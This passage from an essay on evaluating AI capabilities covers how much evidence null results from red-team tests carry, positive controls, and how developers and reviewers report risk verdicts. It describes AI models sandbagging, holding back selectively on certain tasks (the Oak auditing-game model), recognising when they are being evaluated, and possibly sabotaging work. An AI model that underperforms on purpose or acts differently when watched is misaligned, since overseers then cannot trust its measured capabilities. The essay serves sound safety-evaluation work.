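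Without a detection rate, an evaluator can still put an upper limit on how often the model succeeds under the procedure tested. As with pass@k, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 50 failures it gives a limit of 6%, compared with an exact figure of 5.8%. It is less accurate after ten failures, giving 30% instead of 25.9%. The 95% means that a model with a success rate above the limit would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. Calculating the probability that the rate is below the limit would also require a starting probability, so that probability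 is not necessarily 95%.

Drug researchers apply the rule to side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check first how thorough the detection methods were. If a trial of 1,500 patients included no blood tests, zero reported cases of liver damage would put an upper bound only on the rate of damage that patients or doctors notice without such tests. The rate of hidden damage could be much higher.

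If 300 attempts with one prompt all fail, an evaluator can conclude that the success rate with that prompt is below about 1%. That limit doesn't apply to other prompts. A rate below 1% can still matter if a user can make thousands of attempts.

### Evidence per trial

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much evidence a clean result provides when testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The analysis compares two hypotheses. If the risk is elevated, each trial produces harm with probability q₁. If the risk is acceptable, it does so with a lower probability, q₀. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

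Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the risk is elevated. One trial contributes |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits, and the bits from independent trials add up. The rates in this table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Procedure | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts, common harm | 520 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.78 |
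| Fixed list of prompts, rare harm | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Adaptive campaign | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Adaptive campaign, poor discrimination | 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 2.92 |

A single campaign by a skilled tester can thus provide as much evidence as a fixed list of about 4,400 prompts aimed at the rare harm. But a failed campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable only if such campaigns succeed more often against risky models than against acceptable ones. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

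Recomputing Kaur's figures confirms the table but contradicts one claim about it. Kaur writes that two campaigns with the same q₁ differ by two orders of magnitude in the evidence they provide. The campaigns provide 3.17 and 0.58 bits, which differ by a factor of about five.

Another headline result is that, when the harm rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harm in 520 prompts. The arithmetic is right, but both results favour the acceptable hypothesis. A risky model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an acceptable one about three, so even one is fewer than expected. Kaur does mention that a single harm favours the acceptable hypothesis here, but the headline leaves this out. The comparison also doesn't apply when the question is whether a model has an ability at all, since one genuine success proves that it does.

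For a capability evaluation, q₁ is the detection rate and q₀ is the false-positive rate. On a task that is hard to guess or cheat at, q₀ is close to zero. One failure then provides 2.3 bits of evidence against the ability if the detection rate is 80%, and 0.7 bits if it is 40%. If a fifth of models without the ability would pass because of a flaw in the test, a failure at the 80% detection rate provides only 2 bits.

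The evaluator also has to count trials correctly. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or a new random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by miscounting trials.

Even with fixed prompts, results are rarely independent if the prompts are similar. A standard correction divides the number of attempts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. For example, 500 attempts, with ten at each of 50 tasks, are equivalent to about 263 independent attempts if the correlation is 0.1, and only about 91 if it is 0.5. The rule of three gives upper limits of 1.1% and 3.3% for these cases, instead of 0.6%. Kaur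 treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

### A contradiction about "any elicitation"

Kaur also says that if the question is whether a model can produce an output under *any* elicitation procedure, a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many trials are run. The result would then provide almost no evidence, which seems to contradict the 3.17 bits from a single campaign.

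The two figures concern different hypotheses. The 3.17 bits depend on the assumption that the campaign works 90% of the time on a risky model. The hypothesis "capable under some elicitation" doesn't include that assumption, and it covers both models that would succeed with this campaign's elicitation and models that would succeed only with a scaffold nobody has built yet.

Let w be the probability that the procedure can never work on the model, given that the model has the ability, and let q be the detection rate per trial if it can work. Then

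P(n failures | ability) = w + (1 − w)(1 − q)ⁿ

More trials shrink the second term but don't change w, so with no false positives, the likelihood ratio can't fall below w. If w is close to 1, the ratio stays close to 1 regardless of the number of trials, as Kaur says. If w is 10%, enough failures can provide up to 3.3 bits of evidence.

Kaur argues that the output is rare, so even a capable model is likely to fail. Rarity does not justify the phrase "however many trials", because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of failing 520 times in a row but almost no chance of failing 10,000 times. Running more trials can make up for rarity, but it does not help if the procedure cannot produce the output at all.

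### When failures share a cause

The evaluator who starts at 30% might also think there is an even chance that the method cannot work on this model at all, perhaps because the model handles the scaffold's tools badly or because training has taught it to hold back in a way that no prompt of this type will undo. If the method can work, it detects the ability 80% of the time, so the average detection rate across both possibilities is 40%. The table shows the probability that the model has the ability after repeated failures, first treating the attempts as independent, each with a 40% chance of detection, and then including the shared cause of failure.

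| Failures | Treated as independent | Shared cause included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 17.6% |

Only the average detection rate matters after one failure, but after ten failures the two calculations differ by a factor of almost 70. The first few failures make it likely that either the model lacks the ability or the method cannot work on it, and further failures don't help distinguish between those explanations.

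Miller–Rabin has the same weakness when software chooses its bases badly, because the (1/4)ᵗ limit holds only for random bases. Albrecht and colleagues constructed a 1,024-bit composite number that always passed up to 15 rounds of the test in GNU GMP, a widely used mathematics library. The library's random number generator always started from the same state, so anyone could predict the bases for a given number and design a composite that would pass with all of them. Several other libraries picked bases from a fixed list of primes, and the researchers built composites that passed any number of rounds in those libraries.

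A mistaken starting probability caused a different failure in OpenSSL, the encryption library. OpenSSL ran fewer rounds of primality testing on larger numbers, which is reasonable for random numbers because large random composites are especially easy to detect. But an attacker can choose which number gets tested. Albrecht and colleagues built composites that passed as prime with probability 1 in 16, even though the documented guarantee was less than 1 in 10²⁴.

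One remedy they recommend is combining different tests. The Baillie–PSW test runs one round of Miller–Rabin and then a Lucas test, which checks a different property that all primes share. Nobody has found a composite number that passes both, or proved that none exists.

Using different methods helps for the same reason. Suppose a second elicitation method also has a 50% chance of not working on the model at all, independently of the first, and otherwise detects the ability 80% of the time. After one failure with each method, the probability that the model has the ability is 13.4%, compared with 17.6% after ten failures with a single method. After five failures with each, it is 9.7%. After one failure with each of ten such methods, it would be 0.3%, the figure the evaluator wrongly got by treating ten repeats of one method as independent.

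Philosophers of science call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it has known exceptions. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) described cases in which several results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more strongly than the same results from several independent instruments. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers, like a coin toss. It would be very unlikely to give ten positive readings in a row, so such a run is a sign that the instrument works.

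A method that cannot work on a model fails every time, so agreement among its failures is no sign of reliability. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) found that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are consistently biased in this way, although the result is more complicated when sources are only partly independent.

Most elicitation methods are probably only partly independent of one another. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, a model called Oak held back only on hacking puzzles. They report that four methods missed it: two kinds of probe (simple classifiers that read a model's activations), anti-refusal training and training on other tasks. One of the probes was designed after the game specifically to detect underperformance. All four methods relied on examples from outside the hacking puzzles, which may be why they failed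 while training on one solved hacking puzzle succeeded. An evaluator should therefore choose methods that would fail for different reasons, such as a better scaffold and fine-tuning on the task itself, rather than ten rewordings of a prompt, which differ little from one another.

When failed evaluations share a cause, they can also be too weak to support a safety argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. To have 95% confidence in that part, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, assuming the components were independent. Suppose one component is that the model lacks a certain ability, and the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the model has it. Three independent failures at an 80% detection rate would reduce that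 probability to 0.3%, which is low enough for 99.3% confidence. But if there were a 50% chance that the method could not detect the ability at all, no number of failures would bring the probability below 17.6%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make such confidence easier to reach.

### Where detection rates can come from

The most direct way to estimate how often a procedure finds an ability is to run it on a positive control, a model known to have that ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and that nobody can weigh a null result without it. The recovery rates on password-locked models are one example, and evaluators could get others from past elicitation failures, such as GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with buffer overflows.

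A few controls are not enough to estimate a detection rate precisely. Training on one correct solution worked on both underperforming models in the auditing game. But a method with a detection rate of only 22% would succeed both times about 5% of the time, so the result does not rule out a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 80%, a method has to succeed on 14 out of 14 controls. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, five from a trial game and five from the main one, are too few to estimate detection rates.

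To estimate the false-positive rate, the evaluator also needs to test models that lack the ability. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tested a technique that adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt whatever makes it underperform. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was holding back and by 4% on tasks where it was not. The 9% rise is therefore much weaker evidence of hidden ability than it would seem without that comparison.

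Tests on the target model can show whether a method works on that model at all. If fine-tuning brings out an ability that the target was hiding on one set of tasks, the evaluator has some reason to lower the estimate of w for related tasks. This approach is limited because a model may hold back on only one set of tasks, as Oak did.

When people can't measure the detection rate, they can estimate it. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes repeated estimates and sees the others' reasons between rounds, with language models as the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel can arrive at the same wrong number every time. Using a range in the calculation is safer. If the detection rate is between 40% and 80%, one failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 30% to between 7.9% and 20.5%.

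The main objection to positive controls is that their abilities may be easier to elicit than those of the model under test. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more readily than a model that holds back because of its own goals or reasoning and might adapt to the evaluator's methods. Kaur makes a similar point about models that behave differently when they infer they are being tested. The rate measured on the control would then be too high, and the null result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

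A control's ability can also be too easy to detect, even without sandbagging. If the claim concerns a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts, a control that succeeds in 90% will overstate the detection rate. The control should be only just good enough to count as having the ability, and it should resemble the target as closely as possible. A copy of the target trained to hide a similar ability would share the target's difficulties with tools and answer formats, but it might not share whatever might lead the target to sandbag.

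These precautions narrow the gap between control and target. The evaluator can't measure the remaining gap, but they can calculate how large it could be without changing the conclusion. For a single failure to lower the probability from 30% to below 10%, the method must have a detection rate of at least 74% on the target. A method that found the ability in 80% of controls could fall below that rate if the target is slightly harder to elicit. If it found the ability in 95% of controls, its rate on the target could be about 20 percentage points lower and still be high enough.

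## Deciding what the result supports and reporting it

A developer who learns that a model has only an 8% chance of having a dangerous ability needs to know whose resources the estimate is based on. A criminal group with its own engineers might be able to use a model to break into a network even if no ordinary customer could.

### Whose budget counts

An ordinary user writes prompts, uses the tools that come with the product and gives up after a few tries. A well-funded group can pay engineers to build a scaffold, fine-tune a model whose weights it has obtained and make thousands of attempts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines threats partly by who is behind them. One threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might produce known chemical or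 biological weapons. Another concerns new weapons developed by a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. If two days of prompting produce nothing dangerous, that is some evidence about the science graduates but hardly any about the well-resourced team.

The policy also covers AI systems that might carry out sabotage themselves, for instance inside the company that built them. In that case, nobody puts any effort into eliciting the sabotage. The inference budget is whatever compute the company lets the model use, and the attempts add up over the whole deployment. Suppose a model handles a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 sets off dangerous behaviour. The behaviour would occur about ten times a day, but an evaluator who made 1,000 realistic test runs would have a 99% chance of not seeing it.

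Cost can also be part of the threshold. By one of Anthropic's criteria, AI research would count as automated if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model that could do the work at eight times the human cost would not meet this criterion, but the same model would meet it if computing prices fell by half.

An evaluator who is unsure which actor matters can test at the largest plausible budget. This is impractical when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the relevant actor is then anyone who might work on the model in the coming years.

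### Bounding people and bounding the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get a model to do through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm a model might do if something it encounters in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour. Both use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. The first uses a red team in place of attackers, and the second uses a model that the evaluator has pushed to perform as well as possible in place of one that might be performing below its ability.

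Human-bounding elicitation mainly assumes that the red team is better than the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. They could not outdo everyone who works on open models, but they could keep up by reading the same published methods as a lone attacker. The comparison covers labour and skill but not compute. If the contractors stop every run at 2 million tokens and an attacker can use 50 million, they have not shown what the attacker could achieve, however skilled they are.

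Generalization-bounding elicitation needs assumptions about why a model might underperform, and these depend on the method. Some evaluators prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. They have to list the ways it might still underperform, then argue that the training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. The training would probably have exposed and reduced a general reluctance to do harm. But a model that held back on only a few strategically important tasks might never have done so during training, which then could not have corrected it.

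Other evaluators fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. They have to assume that a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, that holding back lowers its training score, and that training then stops it from holding back. Redwood Research describes an evaluator who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on secret collusion between models, and collusion is one of the test tasks, training never penalizes it for holding back. Oak's selective underperformance in the auditing game was similar.

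Evaluators may also be unable to tell from a model's scores that it is holding back. On the research benchmark RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to imitate people could make it worse at the task, so its performance after training would not be an upper limit on what it can do.

Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. If so, prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Evaluators should not assume the same of current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

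### How much is left to elicit

Some researchers think that developers have already done most of the easy elicitation. Reinforcement learning on large numbers of coding and mathematics tasks is itself a form of elicitation, on a much larger scale than any evaluator could manage. If a simple change of prompt or scaffold would greatly improve performance on those tasks, training would probably have produced much of the same improvement.

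On this view, most of the remaining gap is in messier work whose results are hard to check, and evaluators can estimate its size. Suppose a model completes 80% of day-long programming tasks that have automatic tests but only 25% of day-long investigations that don't. A cautious evaluator could assume that better elicitation would raise the 25% to 80%. This estimate holds only for an inference budget like the one used in training, and it requires someone to judge which messy tasks are as hard as which programming tasks.

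Critics reply that people keep finding better ways to use existing models, so failing to think of an improvement today is weak evidence that none exists. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, showed that earlier training had left a lot of ability unused. A deeper objection is that nobody can measure a failure they don't know about. Current elicitation methods could gradually become less effective as models improve, which could do harm without any scheming. Safety arguments tend to miss this possibility because they treat poor elicitation as either harmless or the work of a scheming model that someone would notice.

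Redwood Research gives examples of abilities that the estimate could miss. A model might be able to identify the owner of an anonymous account from writing style, an ability that a hurried human tester would not think to check. A future model might be able to learn from a month of experience on the job even though no training run lasted that long, so developers could not directly train it to show this ability.

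The estimate is reasonable for tasks that closely resemble the training tasks. It is weakest for dangerous tasks, because developers often train models to refuse them and have little reason to train models to do them well. It also depends on the assumption that a model is at least as good at what it trained on as at anything else, which is plausible on average but may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. An evaluator can use the estimate to decide how far to look beyond the observed score, but not as an upper bound on the model's capability.

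### From fixed margins to written arguments

The successive versions of Anthropic's policy show how hard it is to turn these considerations into rules.

| Version | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% of compute | A sixfold buffer | Reassess after three months |
| 2024 | Match the effort expected from attackers | Informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add | Reassess after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements after training |
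| July 2026 | No set amount, but "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | No set amount, but a strong argument for safety recommended | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. When Anthropic dropped the 1% and sixfold figures in 2024, it explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In early December, Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version as current.

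The old effort rule was easy to check but had little to do with what attackers could spend. If a model took $100 million of compute to train, 1% would be $1 million, which is more than a lone criminal could spend and much less than a state could. Matching the attackers' effort makes more sense, but outsiders can check it only if the developer says which attackers it means and how much they could spend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the broader complaint that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that others could verify or prove false, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on this risk even for the coming months.

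The July 2026 policy says that an early argument against sabotage by AI systems may "rely heavily on capability limitations". The August risk report made such an argument, which began with the claim that the models it covered were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills they would need to cause harm without anyone noticing. The report also acknowledged those capabilities might be stronger than the company believed.

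METR reviewed this part of the risk report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

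Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. It is therefore informative about the structure of Anthropic's argument, but it did not include new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, any mistake in measuring them affects the whole conclusion, and the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model.

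METR had access to extensive non-public data for a November review of the same report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is high. A model that poses a low risk may still have crossed some thresholds, so a verdict should name the threshold it concerns.

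### What academic papers leave out

Readers can judge a verdict only if they know how the evaluators tested the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often academic papers report this. They used a language model to classify 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. Nearly all the papers were published between January 2022 and April 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor could also extract details from the full text of about 4,760 of them.

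| Detail | Share of full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that applied to the model | 1.18% |

Full reporting rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3% in 2026, but none of the 705 education papers reported fully. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. A reader could easily take a failure by one cheap model, with reasoning switched off and no tools, as a finding about what AI can do.

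The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best public model on Epoch AI's capability index, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4.5. But for most papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

The audit covers all evaluations, not just those that found a model lacking. It found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. But missing details weaken a negative result more, because readers who don't know the settings can't tell which budgets or methods the failure is evidence against. The original results may still be right, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations.

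### When a verdict expires

A negative verdict can become outdated even if the model never changes. If tokens get cheaper, the same money buys more of them, and eventually it buys more than the evaluator tested. If the price halves every h months, the time until this happens is

h × log₂(tokens tested / tokens the budget buys today)

Suppose an attacker can spend $100 on each task and tokens cost $10 per million, so the budget buys 10 million tokens. If the price halves every eight months, a test that allowed up to 40 million tokens per task covers the attacker's budget for 16 months, while a test that allowed only 10 million stops covering it as soon as the price falls.

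A better scaffold can suddenly change an evaluation's result, and no formula predicts when someone will publish one. An evaluator who saw GPT-4 Turbo exploit 5% of the buffer overflows could not have predicted when a better scaffold, Project Naptime, would appear. Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and rerunning the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Nobody can recall published weights, so the evaluator has to forecast before release how much methods will improve and budgets will grow.

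A verdict should state in advance what would trigger a retest:

- The stated budget buys more tokens than the evaluator tested.
- Someone publishes a scaffold or training method that clearly raises scores on similar tasks.
- The developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, or lets customers fine-tune it.
- Someone reports a genuine success or finds a flaw in the test.
- A fixed date passes, in case nobody noticed any of the other changes.

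A conclusion about one model is also weak evidence about its successor. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In the first, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A developer that waited for a released model to fail its safety tests would have less time to prepare.

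### From forty failures to a verdict

The following case is invented, including its prices. A developer wants to know whether a criminal group could use its model to break into small companies' networks. An evaluator gives the model one attempt at each of 40 practice intrusions, with a standard scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the model completes none.

The evaluator writes down the claim to test, that the group could get this model to complete at least one in ten such intrusions. The group can fine-tune the model and spend $200 on each intrusion, plus a one-time $50,000 on elicitation. At $5 per million tokens, $200 buys 40 million tokens, so the test used only a sixteenth of the group's budget for each task.

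The transcripts show that three tasks were broken. In 28 runs the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, in five it refused, and in four it submitted a wrong answer and stopped. The 37 failures on working tasks put the success rate below about 8% with 95% confidence, but only for that scaffold and token limit. If the work ended here, the report should say "not shown":

> The model completed none of 37 working intrusion tasks in one attempt each, using the standard scaffold and up to 2.5 million tokens ($12.50) per task. It ran out of tokens in 28 attempts and refused in five. The evaluators did not test larger budgets, other scaffolds or fine-tuning, so the result does not show what a group with $200 per task could achieve.

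The evaluator decides to continue. Because they have read the failures, these tasks can no longer give a fair final score, so they repair the broken ones and use all 40 for development. They spend $50,000, an amount the group could also spend, on a scaffold that keeps better notes and on fine-tuning the model with 100 solved intrusions. They then test the model on 40 new tasks, making three attempts at each with the new scaffold alone and three with both the scaffold and fine-tuning. Each attempt is capped at 80 million tokens, twice what the group can afford today. The 240 attempts could cost up to $96,000.

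The model again completes no intrusions. Its success rate is zero at every token budget, which can't show whether more tokens would help, so the evaluator measures partial progress. On average, the model completes three of the ten steps in an intrusion by 2.5 million tokens and five by 20 million, then gets no further.

The model solves none of the 40 new tasks, so the upper limit on the share of tasks it can solve is about 7%. This is hardly lower than before, but it now applies to a much larger budget and better elicitation. The evaluator also runs the procedure on 14 copies of the model that colleagues taught a similar skill and then trained to hide it, to estimate how often the procedure would detect the ability. The procedure finds the skill in all 14, which suggests a detection rate above 80%.

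The evaluator started with a 20% probability that the claim was true and allows a 10–20% chance that the procedure cannot work on this model at all. With a detection rate of 80%, the probability falls to about 7–8%. The developer had agreed beforehand to call anything below 10% "unlikely", a threshold that should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The verdict would change if the chance that the procedure cannot work were above about 31%, so the report should state that assumption:

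> It is unlikely (about 7–8%) that a group spending $200 per intrusion and $50,000 on elicitation could get this model to complete one in ten intrusions of this kind. The model completed none of 40 new tasks in 240 attempts of up to 80 million tokens, with an improved scaffold and with or without fine-tuning. The same procedure found a hidden skill in all 14 control models. The estimate assumes a 20% probability, before these tests, that such a group could succeed, and a 10–20% chance that the procedure cannot work on this model. The evaluators should retest the model after six months, or sooner if tokens cost less than $2.50 per million, a better scaffold appears, or the developer changes the model.

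The same 240 failures could support a weaker conclusion. Suppose the model had still been getting further into the intrusions at 80 million tokens, and the procedure had found the skill in only eight of the 14 controls. At that detection rate, the probability would be about 11–12%, even before allowing for the error in an estimate from so few controls. The report should then say "undetermined":

The tests do not settle whether a group spending $200 per intrusion and $50,000 on elicitation could get this model to complete one in ten intrusions of this kind. The model completed none of 40 new tasks, but it was still making progress at 80 million tokens, and the elicitation procedure missed a hidden skill in six of 14 control models. A firmer conclusion would require longer runs and an elicitation method that works on more of the controls. Until then, the developer should not assume that the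 model lacks the ability.

Tests can also be inconclusive because a model does too well. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the tests, trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Because METR reported that the tests alone could not provide a limit, readers could see how much its judgment depended on the other evidence.
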